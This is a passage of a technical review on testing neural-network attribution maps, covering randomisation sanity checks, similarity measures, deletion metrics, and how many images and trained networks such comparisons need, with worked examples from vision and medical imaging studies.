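| Workers share random numbers | Return the random numbers themselves for two epochs and look for repeats |
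| Saved weights did not load | Compare the weights before and after loading |
| Part of the network did not train | Compare each layer before and after training |
| The program ignores a noise setting | Make the noise strong enough to hide the object |
| The program reads old stored features | Delete the stored file and repeat the test |
| Attribution ignores the requested class | Compare maps for two objects in different parts of a photograph |

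An ablation's control should measure what the ablation removed. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* recommends reporting this figure next to the effect. In that study, it would have made the mistake obvious immediately, because 100% of the links remained.

Researchers can also break the code on purpose, for example by making the function that adds fog stop with an error or by replacing one model's last layer with zeros. If the program still finishes with the same result, it did not use the part they broke. This test takes a few minutes on a small set of images and requires no retraining. A more drastic version replaces all of a network's weights with random numbers, and some attribution maps hardly change even then.

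## Attribution maps that survive randomising the network

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an attribution map for it should look different from the map for a trained network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this comparison as a negative control in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and several popular methods did badly. Guided backpropagation, for example, gave almost the same map for a child's skeletal X-ray whether the network had learned to estimate bone age or had entirely random weights.

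Researchers still disagree about what the randomisation test establishes. If a map fails, that is good evidence that it cannot support certain claims about a model, but a pass is only weak evidence that the map is right.

### The two tests

In the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output. After each stage they compared the new map with the original. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained. They also tested small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

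In the label test, the small networks were trained on shuffled labels until their accuracy on the training images exceeded 95%. Such a network has memorised the training labels and does no better than chance on new images. If its map for a handwritten zero looks like the map from a network trained on the correct labels, the map does not depend on what the network learned about zeros.

| Method | How it makes the map | Response to random weights |
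|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the gradient of the class score for each pixel | Changed |
| Grad-CAM | Weights the last convolutional layer's outputs by their average gradients | Changed |
| Gradient times input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel value | Depended on the similarity measure |
| Integrated gradients | Averages gradients between a blank image and the photograph, then multiplies by the difference between the two | Depended on the similarity measure |
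| Guided backpropagation | Passes the gradient back but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU | Barely changed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps | Barely changed |

Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between maps using Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two maps rank the pixels, and computed it both with and without the signs of the scores. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches, and a third measure that compares the directions of edges. To calibrate the measures, they compared random noise with gradient maps for 50 ImageNet photographs, and all the averages were within 0.002 of zero.

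Noise is a weak baseline, however, because two maps of the same photograph may both show its outlines even if neither reflects anything the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that has a single convolutional layer. In that network, a pixel's gradient depends only on which nearby neurons are active. The pattern of active neurons is the same throughout a patch of plain sky, so the gradient is uniform, but the pattern changes at the edge of a roof. The map therefore shows the roof's outline even when the weights are random.

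### Why some methods ignore later layers

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) explains why many methods that modify backpropagation barely respond to the last layers. Several of these methods, including one common version of LRP, keep only positive contributions. At each layer they divide every neuron's score among its inputs in non-negative shares, and repeating this division evens out the differences.

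Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes two thirds of its score to the input directly below it and one third to the other. If the whole score starts on the first neuron, the split is 67% to 33% after one layer and 50.6% to 49.4% after four. If it starts on the second neuron, the split after four layers is 49.4% to 50.6%. If the two starting neurons represented "cat" and "dog", the maps for the two classes would be almost the same.

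In general, the product of many such layers approaches a matrix of the form cγᵀ, where c and γ are fixed vectors. Multiplying it by any starting vector v gives

cγᵀv = (γᵀv) × c

The term in brackets is a single number, so the last layers can change the scale of the map but not its pattern. Programs usually rescale maps before displaying them, which removes the difference in scale.

Negative numbers can prevent this convergence. If a layer turns (1, 0) into (1, 1) and (0, 1) into (−1, 1), the two results stay at right angles however often the step is repeated. The plain gradient contains both signs and does not converge, and neither does the basic form of LRP, which equals gradient times input on a ReLU network.

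To measure the effect, Sixt and colleagues started with pairs of random score vectors at the last layer, passed them back through the network, and calculated the cosine similarity of the results. They used 200 images and five random vectors per image. For almost all the modified methods, the similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means an identical pattern.

The exception was DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's value with its value on a reference image and lets positive and negative contributions affect each other. When the researchers removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. This strongly supports their explanation, because they changed only the feature that should matter. The proof does not cover guided backpropagation, which zeroes negative values during the backward pass, but that method also failed to respond to the last layers.

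As a result, these maps hardly depend on the class. The SSIM between the map for the correct class and the map for a random class was close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, one version of LRP gave nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Such a map may still show useful low-level detail, but it cannot show why the network chose one animal over the other.

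### Telling a property of the method from a coding fault

An unchanged map can also come from a program that failed to replace the weights or computed the map for the wrong network. Sixt and colleagues got different guided backpropagation maps when they randomised the early layers, and they confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the maps identical in the 2018 results. The bug explains only part of those results, because the maps from their own code still did not change when they randomised the last layer. The early X-ray example used a fully random network, so the bug may have affected it as well.

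Four quick checks help to separate the two causes:

- **Compare the class scores.** They should change when the last layer is random.
- **Run the plain gradient through the same code.** Its map should change, so it serves as a positive control for the program.
- **Randomise only the first layer.** Guided backpropagation multiplies by that layer's weights in its final step, so its map should change even if it ignores the last layer.
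- **Look at the map before rescaling.** In versions of LRP that share out the whole class score, the pixel scores add up to roughly that score. If the class score changed but the total did not, the program may have loaded a stored map.

If a method passes all four checks and still gives the same map after the last layer is randomised, it probably ignores that layer. Getting the same result from a second, independently written implementation would make this more certain.

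### Similarity measures and signs

The strongest technical objection concerns SSIM, because pure noise gets an excellent score. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, start from the formula for two patches A and B:

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ is a patch's mean, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Suppose the means are equal, both variances are 0.05 and C₂ is 0.0009. Two maps with a correlation of 0.5 have an SSIM of 0.50. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of zero and an SSIM of about 0.01, so noise appears far more sensitive to the weights even though it contains no information about them.

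Gradients in ReLU networks are noisy, so part of the plain gradient's success in the test may come from noise. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test cannot rank methods, because it does not separate a method's noise from its response to the weights. This is sound when comparing a noisy method with a smooth one, but it does not justify using a method whose map stays nearly identical when the class changes.

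Different similarity measures can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same maps. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested integrated gradients on an Inception network with and without the final multiplication by the image. Without it, the SSIM after randomisation was about half as large, so the multiplication had copied the photograph's structure into the map. But the rank correlation fell almost to zero for both versions as soon as the last layer was random. The usual version, which includes the multiplication, therefore responds poorly to randomisation when measured by SSIM but well when measured by rank correlation. The main plots come from ten random draws on one image, although averages over ten images were similar.

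Whether researchers keep the signs matters just as much. Suppose 80% of an image is black (zero) and the rest is uniformly white. Multiplying this image by two unrelated random gradients gives two maps that are both zero in the black area. If researchers remove the signs, the maps' rank correlation is about 0.98, because both maps rank every white pixel above every black one. If they keep the signs, the correlation is about zero. Binder and colleagues cite work in which integrated gradients failed the test on absolute values but passed it on signed ones. Researchers should therefore test the map in the form they show to readers, since a pass on signed values does not mean that a map of absolute values would also pass.

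### The order of randomisation and the choice of task

Randomising from the output downwards leaves the early layers trained for most of the test. Binder and colleagues point out that if those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can. A correct map should give the lake a low score before and after randomisation, so the two maps should be somewhat similar. Binder and colleagues kept the first part of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, and randomised the rest with five seeds. LRP maps continued to give low scores to features such as grass and water.

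Randomising layers sometimes barely changes the network's output. In ResNet-34, shortcuts carry information around each group of layers, and the class scores before and after randomising some layers were clearly correlated. Randomising one late layer left the attribution map largely the same, as it should when the output barely changes. A paper needs to report how much the output changed at each stage, because the test depends on that change. Randomising every layer removes most of this problem, though the maps being compared still come from the same architecture and photograph.

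The choice of task and data can also determine whether a method passes the randomisation test. MNIST images contain a digit on a plain background, so even a random network's map has little to highlight except the digit. Yona and Greenfeld show this dependence on the data in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) and control for it by designing images with more than one object. One network learned to identify a shape, another learned to identify a digit, and a third had random weights. A good method should highlight the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

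Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. This is consistent with the finding about later layers, because networks trained on different tasks can also differ in their early layers, and guided backpropagation can respond to those differences while ignoring the last layer. Yona and Greenfeld warn that their modified test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, reasonably concludes that a failure applies to a combination of method, model and task, not to the method everywhere.

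### What passing the test leaves open

A map is faithful if its high scores mark the parts of the image that affected the output. Random noise passes the weight test but is not faithful. A less extreme example is a mixed version of LRP, which uses the basic rule for the last layers and a converging rule for the earlier ones. On VGG-16 its maps change after randomisation, but Sixt and colleagues found that the change is mainly in the coarse brightness of different regions. The fine detail, which readers may take as evidence about the prediction, stays fixed.

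Methods that fail the randomisation test can do well on other tests. Binder and colleagues covered parts of each image with blurred patches and checked whether the map predicted the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. But Sixt and colleagues cite an experiment that retrained networks after removing the highest-scored pixels. In that experiment, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients both did worse than choosing pixels at random. Attribution metrics have their own reliability problems, so neither result settles which maps are faithful.

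### Object detectors

An object detector names each object and draws a box around it, so researchers can compute a map for the class or for one side of the box. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the weight test to Faster R-CNN, SSD and EfficientDet-D0. They tested guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a smoothed version of each on 15 images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They used SSIM and also scored the maps by eye on six criteria, such as whether a random network's map looked like an edge drawing.

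EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 with all four methods and SSD scored 5. Faster R-CNN scored 5 with integrated gradients but only 1 with guided backpropagation. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the attribution method.

Part of this has a simpler explanation. Guided backpropagation removes negative gradients at ReLUs, but EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so the method reduces to the plain gradient. Its success on this network is therefore not evidence about guided backpropagation on other networks. For Faster R-CNN, the maps contained a checkerboard pattern both before and after randomisation, which raised the SSIM between them.

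The study's findings are also inconsistent. According to the results section, every method passed the weight test, but according to the conclusion, only EfficientDet-D0 passed both tests. Yet the researchers ran the label test only on a version of SSD that detects marine debris, and no method failed it. Because the study used 15 images and a visual score, it is best read as showing that the test can be extended to detectors, and it cannot establish which detector is easiest to explain.

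### Random networks as a null hypothesis

The original test checks whether a map changes. More recent work tests whether the trained network gives a better result than random networks do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for testing many regions at once.

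For neural networks, the paper proposes running the whole analysis on B randomised copies of the network. If k of them score at least as well as the trained network, then

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)

Suppose an attribution map places 40% of its total score inside the lungs on a set of chest X-rays, although the lungs cover only 25% of the images. A random network could produce the same result because the ribs and lung borders have strong edges. If 30 of 100 random networks also reach 40%, then p = 31/101, or 0.31, and the score is not evidence that the model learned to examine the lungs. If only one random network reached 40%, p would be 0.02.

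The test takes little compute because random networks need no training. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value of 0.048 if none of them matches the trained network, and 100 can give a p-value as low as 0.0099.

The comparison network determines what the test can show. Randomising all the weights tests whether training mattered at all, while randomising one block tests whether that block mattered. A partly trained network tests whether the result appeared only later in training, and one trained on shuffled labels tests whether correct labels were necessary. Authors should choose the version that matches their claim, so a comparison with a fully random network is not enough to support a claim about a late layer.

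The paper's experiments use language models and probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal values. On film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT clearly beat random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. On part-of-speech labelling, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the randomised copies. A random network can preserve much of the information in its input, so a probe can succeed even if the network has learned nothing about the task. The same should be true of images, but these experiments do not measure how often this effect leads to false claims in vision.

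*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites similar results for other interpretability methods. In 2025, Heap and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal values into many separate features, and found apparently meaningful features in random language models. Sutter and colleagues proved that some methods for matching a network to a proposed algorithm can also succeed on random networks.

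Beating random networks is still a weak test of an attribution map. Suppose a pneumonia detector can give its answer from either a cloudy patch in the lung or the hospital's metal marker. A map showing only the patch and a map showing only the marker might both beat every random network. Researchers would need to alter the patch and the marker separately, and then together, to learn that either one is sufficient.

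### Reporting a randomisation test

A paper that uses this control should give enough detail for readers to see what changed and what the comparison could detect:

- **The randomisation:** which layers the researchers randomised and in what order, the distribution of the new weights, whether they also reset the batch-normalisation values, and the number of random draws
- **The network's output:** how much the class scores changed at each stage
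- **The maps:** the exact attribution rule, the class explained, any multiplication by the image, and whether the researchers rescaled the scores or removed their signs
- **The similarity:** results from at least two measures, with reference values for noise and for an edge detector applied to the same photographs
- **The images:** how many there were, how the researchers chose them, and an interval for the average similarity
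- **The null hypothesis, if there is one:** the type of random network, the score compared, the number of networks and the p-value

Researchers can also address the problem with noise by adding a barely visible disturbance to each image and comparing the trained network's maps before and after. If these maps already differ greatly while the class scores stay the same, a low similarity after randomisation is weak evidence that the maps depend on the weights. A map for a second class is also worth including, because it takes no retraining and directly tests whether the map can explain the network's choice between the two classes.

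## How many images and networks an attribution result needs

An attribution map that changes when the network's weights are randomized may still misrepresent what the trained network used. Researchers therefore compare attribution methods by scoring many maps with an attribution metric and averaging the scores. That average depends on which images and trained networks they use. Studies often use a thousand or more images but only one to three networks.

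Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that common metrics rank the same attribution methods differently from one image to the next. A small change in how a metric deletes pixels also changed which method ranked first.

### How a deletion metric works

Most of their experiments used the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For one image and one map, a program computes it as follows:

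1. Sort the pixels by their attribution scores.
2. Replace the highest-scored pixel and record how far the probability of the predicted class has fallen from its original value.
3. Replace the next pixel too and record the total fall again, continuing until L pixels are gone.
4. Add up the L recorded falls and divide by L + 1.

In symbols,

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) × Σₖ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)]

where f is the probability of the class, x₀ is the original image, xₖ is the image after k replacements, and k runs from 1 to L. Suppose the probability starts at 0.9 and drops to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 over three replacements. The falls are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so the AOPC is 1.5/4, or 0.375. A worse map of the same image might cause falls of only 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which gives 0.15. A method's overall score is its average over all the images.

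The program can also delete the lowest-scored pixels first, and the output should then fall only slightly if the map is good. Another metric, faithfulness, replaces one pixel at a time, puts it back, and correlates the changes in the output with the map's scores.

### Agreement between images

Tomsett and colleagues tested one small network with 86% accuracy on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They compared four attribution methods: the size of the gradient, gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP that gives no negative scores) and SHAP, which estimates each pixel's contribution relative to a set of reference images. They added an edge detector as a baseline because its output doesn't depend on the network.

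Each image produces its own ranking of the methods. To measure how well these rankings agree, Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic from psychological testing:

α = 1 − D_o/D_e

Here D_o is the observed disagreement between rankings and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. α is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The table gives α for the four real methods, with 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels deleted to compute the AOPC.

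| Metric | Replacement: average colour | Replacement: random colours |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC, highest-scored pixels first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, lowest-scored pixels first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Including the edge detector raised the values in the top row to 0.48 and 0.22, because it usually ranked near the bottom. Adding an obviously bad method can therefore make a metric look more reliable, so α means little unless a paper lists the methods used to compute it.

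These values are easier to interpret with only two methods. If method A beats method B on a share q of many images, α is approximately (2q − 1)². An α of 0.37 means A wins on about 80% of images, and an α of 0.13 means it wins on about 68%.

Tomsett and colleagues are right that the average score doesn't reliably predict how methods will rank on a single future image, which matters to a doctor looking at one patient's map. But they are too pessimistic about averages over many images. If one method beats another on 68% of images, it will win on the majority of 50 randomly chosen images more than 99% of the time. With 10,000 images, the confidence intervals around the average scores were so narrow that they were barely visible on the plots.

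### The choice of replacement pixels

More images do not help when the metric favours the wrong method. Gradient times input had the best AOPC for deleting the highest-scored pixels first when the average colour replaced the deleted pixels, but SHAP had the best when random colours did. Gradient size and deep Taylor decomposition tied under the average colour but differed clearly under random colours.

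Replacing every pixel along an edge with the same colour leaves a line where the edge was, so the network may still recognise the shape. Random colours break up the line, but they also add noise, because another draw would give a different score. This may be why α was lower for the random-colour version of the metric.

When the program deleted the lowest-scored pixels first, the ranking reversed, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition doing best and gradient times input doing worst. Methods that highlight edges give low scores to large areas of plain colour, and replacing a patch of sky with the average colour removes little that the network needs. An edge detector cannot show what a network relied on, so its success is good evidence that this metric was measuring something other than that.

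Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*, also found that different ways of perturbing the input gave inconsistent results for video classification networks. They criticize deletion for producing adversarial inputs. A half-deleted image looks unlike anything in the training data, so the class probability may fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the evidence is gone. Some metrics instead start from an empty input and insert the highest-scored pixels. A paper that reports both versions lets readers see whether the ranking depends on which one is used.

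### A metric that deletes nothing

Researchers can avoid replacement pixels by combining images. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, built mosaics of four photographs, two from a target class and two from other classes. An attribution map for "tabby cat" should put its positive scores on the cats. The map's precision is the share of its total positive score that falls on the target photographs, so a map that ignores the class should get about 0.5.

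They computed α for the precision rankings of eight attribution methods.

| Mosaics | Number | ResNet-50 | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby cats and sports cars | 200 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| All ImageNet classes | 10,000 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Two similar breeds of mountain dog | 200 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Agreement was much better than in the 2019 experiment, at least for ResNet-50 on classes that are easy to tell apart. The best method still depended on the network. LIME, which fits a simple model to the effects of hiding image regions, had the best average precision on ResNet-50 but the fifth best on VGG-11.

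High agreement does not make a metric valid. Fresz and colleagues also measured sensitivity, the share of the total score on the target photographs that is positive. For four methods on ResNet-50, its α was 0.98 on the mountain dogs, while α for precision was only 0.24. A method that rarely gives negative scores gets a sensitivity near 1 on every mosaic, whether or not it can tell the breeds apart. The 0.98 therefore probably reflects each method's stable tendency to give few or many negative scores, rather than an ability to find the right dog. Fresz and colleagues point out that precision can be misleading too, since a map that highlights a single pixel on a target photograph would get a perfect score.

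### How many images a comparison needs

Once researchers have chosen a metric, they can calculate how many images they need. The calculation requires the smallest difference worth detecting, d, and the standard deviation s of the paired difference, which is method A's score minus method B's score on the same image. It also requires the power, the probability that the study will find a significant result if the true difference is d. For 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level,

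n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/d²

If s is 0.20 and d is 0.02, the formula gives 7.84 × 100, or 784 images. It also gives the smallest difference that a study of a given size can reliably detect.

| Images | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.04 |
| 784 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 |

A study of 50 images would detect a true difference of 0.02 only about 11% of the time. The measured difference has to exceed 0.055 to be significant in a study of that size, so any significant result would be more than 2.7 times the true difference. A non-significant result is only weak evidence that the methods are equally good.

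It is hard to know s in advance. Researchers can estimate it from a pilot study, but an estimate of 0.20 from 20 images is compatible with a true value between 0.15 and 0.29. The study could then need anywhere from about 450 to 1,670 images, so it is wise to plan for more images than the formula gives for the pilot estimate.

How many images pairing saves depends on the metric. If two methods' scores have equal variances and a correlation r across images, a paired comparison needs 1 − r times as many images as an unpaired one with the same number of images per method. In Tomsett and colleagues' experiment, the average correlation between methods reached 0.67 for the AOPC but only 0.13 to 0.18 for faithfulness. Pairing would therefore save about two thirds of the images for the AOPC and less than a fifth for faithfulness.

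Comparing many methods further increases the number of images needed. Eight methods form 28 pairs, and a simple correction for 28 tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0018. Detecting a difference of 0.02 between any given pair then takes about 1,570 images instead of 784.

### Patches, frames and repeated scans

The calculation counts independent images, and frames from one video are not independent. If each source supplies m items and the score differences within a source have a correlation ρ, the effective number of items is

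n/(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Fifty videos of 32 frames contain 1,600 frames. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 97 independent frames, far short of 784. Recording more videos would help much more than taking more frames from each.

Medical datasets often contain several scans of each patient. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) report that one group in their brain-scan training data has 433 scans from 86 people. They also keep each person's scans entirely in either the training data or the test data, and they give the size of the test set in people.

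Regions within one map are not independent either. Achara and colleagues divide each image into blocks, rank the blocks by attribution, and correlate the rankings from different networks. To get a p-value, they shuffle the blocks 10,000 times. With blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224 by 224 image has 196 blocks. But for a standard ResNet-50 at that size, Grad-CAM enlarges a grid of only 7 by 7 values, so neighbouring blocks get similar scores. Shuffling the blocks individually destroys this similarity and makes the p-values too small. Most of their correlations are above 0.75, so correcting for this might not change whether they are significant, but a weaker correlation could look significant only because of the enlargement.

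### Choosing which images to test

Six clear maps in a paper show that a method can produce such maps, but not how often it does. If the researchers chose the six from hundreds, a much worse method could have produced equally good examples.

Testing only correctly classified images is a milder restriction, but it also changes the claim. Suppose method A beats method B by 0.03 on the 86% of images a network gets right and loses by 0.05 on the other 14%. A's average lead across all images is about 0.019. Someone who wants to know why the network makes mistakes should choose B, but results from only the correctly classified images would favor A.

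Tomsett and colleagues' network gave 59% of the test images a confidence above 0.99. When they deleted the lowest-scored pixels first, the methods that produce negative scores did worse than random deletion on the full test set, but better than random on the 1,600 images with a confidence of at most 0.8. Testing only on the less confident predictions would therefore have reversed the conclusion about these methods.

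If a study compares two networks and keeps only the images each one classifies correctly, it tests them on different sets of images. Keeping only the images that both classify correctly allows a paired comparison, but the result then applies only to images that are easy for both.

### The sizes of published studies

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight attribution methods on chest X-rays. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested attribution maps for networks that process ultrasound videos of the heart. The table compares the sizes of these and the other studies.

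| Study | Test set | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Tomsett and colleagues | 10,000 small photographs | 1 |
| Fresz and colleagues | 10,000 ImageNet mosaics and two sets of 200 | 2 architectures, each in a standard and a modified version |
| Arun and colleagues | 1,068 X-rays (246 with a collapsed lung) and 1,486 X-rays (601 with pneumonia) | 2 of one architecture and 1 of another for each set |
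| Achara and colleagues | 1,000 faces, 1,000 chest X-rays and brain scans of 502 people | Several seeds in a test on the faces |
| Han and Kim | 1,276 videos of adults and 1,182 of children | 3 seeds of one architecture and 1 of another |

All of these have enough images to detect fairly small differences, provided the standard deviation is near 0.20. Some of the randomisation tests used far fewer images. Padmanabhan and colleagues, for example, used 15 photographs for object detectors. The number of abnormal images can matter more than the total. Whether a map finds a collapsed lung can be tested only on X-rays that have one, so that comparison uses 246 of the 1,068 images.

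### Maps from separately trained networks

A claim about an attribution method or a type of network needs results from several trained networks, because two networks with nearly the same accuracy can produce quite different attribution maps. One network is enough if the claim is only about that particular deployed network.

Arun and colleagues trained two InceptionV3 networks and one DenseNet121 on each set of X-rays. They then used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to compare the maps of each X-ray. In the text, they give exact averages only for the most and least similar methods, but they also name the methods that exceeded 0.5.

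| Method | Collapsed lung, two InceptionV3s | Collapsed lung, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 | Pneumonia, two InceptionV3s | Pneumonia, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.643 | 0.487 | 0.836 | 0.754 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | above 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM | below 0.5 | below 0.5 | above 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Guided backpropagation | below 0.5 | below 0.5 | above 0.5 | below 0.5 |
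| Integrated gradients, plain or smoothed | below 0.5 | below 0.5 | below 0.5 | below 0.5 |
| Gradient | below 0.5 | 0.169 | below 0.5 | below 0.5 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.176 | below 0.5 | 0.270 | 0.184 |

XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, gave the most consistent maps. As a benchmark, Arun and colleagues trained pairs of networks to mark the abnormality directly. The similarity between paired outputs was 0.976 for collapsed lungs and 0.802 for pneumonia. The first figure is inflated because the networks output black wherever they find nothing, and two black areas match perfectly.

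The threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, because an SSIM of 0.5 means different things for smooth maps and noisy ones. Arun and colleagues' supplement contains two better reference points. The first is the average similarity between a single network's maps of different X-rays, taken over 50 random pairs. The second is the similarity between the trained network's maps and those of a copy with random weights.

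| Maps compared | XRAI, collapsed lung | XRAI, pneumonia | SmoothGrad, collapsed lung | SmoothGrad, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same X-ray, two trained networks | 0.643 | 0.836 | 0.176 | 0.270 |
| Different X-rays, one trained network | 0.631 | 0.646 | 0.314 | 0.315 |
| Same X-ray, trained and random network | 0.814 | 0.723 | 0.565 | 0.253 |

XRAI's score of 0.643 for collapsed lungs now looks much less impressive. Its maps of the same patient from two networks were hardly more alike than its maps of two different patients from one network, and a trained network's map was more similar to a random network's map than to another trained network's. SmoothGrad's maps of the same X-ray from two networks were less alike than its maps of unrelated X-rays. Only XRAI's result for pneumonia is clearly above both reference points.

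The similarity measure also affects the ranking. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), an earlier and shorter paper by the same group, used rank correlation on the pneumonia X-rays. Grad-CAM's maps were the most similar across architectures by that measure, whereas XRAI's were the most similar by SSIM.

With only two replicates, each figure for the InceptionV3s comes from a single pair of networks, and the spread that Arun and colleagues report describes variation between X-rays. More X-rays would measure that pair's similarity more precisely but would not show whether another pair would be similar. Both networks also started from the same ImageNet weights, so networks trained from scratch might differ more. Surprisingly, SmoothGrad's maps for collapsed lungs were more alike across architectures than within one, but this could be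 chance because each figure comes from one pair of networks. Five networks would have given ten pairs, though the pairs would not have been independent because each network would have belonged to four of them.

### Other evidence on seeds

In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022) changed only training details such as the random seed and the order of the images. On a large collection of chest X-rays, their measure of explanation consistency averaged about 33% for neural networks, compared with 94% for kernel methods, an older family of models. Many kernel methods have a single best solution for a given dataset, so the order of the images should hardly matter, which makes them a useful positive control. The 33% is not comparable with an SSIM of 0.33, because the measures differ. For handwritten digits, the supplement compares SHAP maps from two networks on one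 random image per class. These images illustrate the problem but are too few to measure it.

Achara and colleagues got more stable results by taking the median rank of each block over the whole test set. Their method, OSCAR, looks for shortcuts, such as a hair-colour classifier that relies on whether a face looks male or female. It compares the classifier's ranking with that of a network trained to predict gender. On the face images, the main correlations changed little when they retrained the networks with new seeds.

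This is compatible with the low consistency that Watson and colleagues found. A median over 1,000 faces removes most of the variation in individual maps, so a study can establish that a type of network tends to rely on the lower half of the face even if its map of any one face is unreliable. Achara and colleagues computed their confidence intervals by resampling the test images, so the intervals leave out variation between seeds. The plot of repeated seeds covers only the faces.

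### How many networks a comparison needs

The earlier calculation can include both sources of variation. Suppose that method A's average lead over method B varies between retrained networks with a standard deviation of 0.02, and that it varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.20, as before. With k networks tested on the same n images, the standard error of the lead is roughly

√(0.02²/k + 0.20²/n)

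This assumes that an image favouring A on one network favours it equally on the others. Detecting a lead of 0.02 with 80% power requires a standard error of at most 0.02/2.8, or 0.0071.

| Images | Networks needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37 |
| 2,000 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 9 |

The result needs at least eight networks, however many images are used. The 784 images from the first calculation would be enough only if retraining did not change the lead. If the standard deviation between networks were 0.01, the minimum would fall to two networks, but two are too few to estimate that standard deviation well. The actual requirement is somewhat higher than the table shows, because small samples need a multiplier larger than 1.96.

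### Repeating a random ablation

Some metrics contain randomness of their own, and repeating the measurement shows how much it matters. Han and Kim's networks estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. To test whether a network uses the ventricle, they replaced the ventricle's pixels with pixels drawn at random from elsewhere in the ultrasound image. They measured how much the estimate changed and subtracted the change caused by replacing a control region of equal area.

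Another random draw would give a slightly different answer for the same video. Han and Kim therefore made two independent batches of three draws for every video and averaged each batch. If A and B are the two averages, the reliability of the combined result is

λ = Cov(A, B)/Var((A + B)/2)

Real differences between videos affect both batches, so they contribute to the covariance, while noise from the random pixels affects each batch separately and contributes only to the variance. Suppose the real differences have a variance of 4 and the noise in each batch has a variance of 1. The covariance is then 4 and the variance of the combined average is 4.5, so λ is 4/4.5, or 0.89, compared with 1 if there were no noise.

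Han and Kim got values of 0.899, 0.957 and 0.981 in three conditions. These are high, but they apply to the average of six draws. If the draws are equally noisy, a single draw would have had a reliability of only about 0.60 in the worst condition and 0.90 in the best. A study that ablated each video once might therefore have misjudged many individual videos. (The paper also gives correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 between batches. The lowest reliability would correspond to about 0.82 if the batches had equal variances, so one of the figures may need checking.)

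A high λ shows only that repeating the experiment with new random pixels would give much the same result. When Han and Kim replaced the ventricle in just the two frames that an expert had traced, one network's estimate changed no more than when they replaced the control region. When they replaced the ventricle in all 32 frames, the estimate changed twice as much as for the control. The network could apparently recover the information from the other 30 frames, and repeating the two-frame experiment would not have revealed this.

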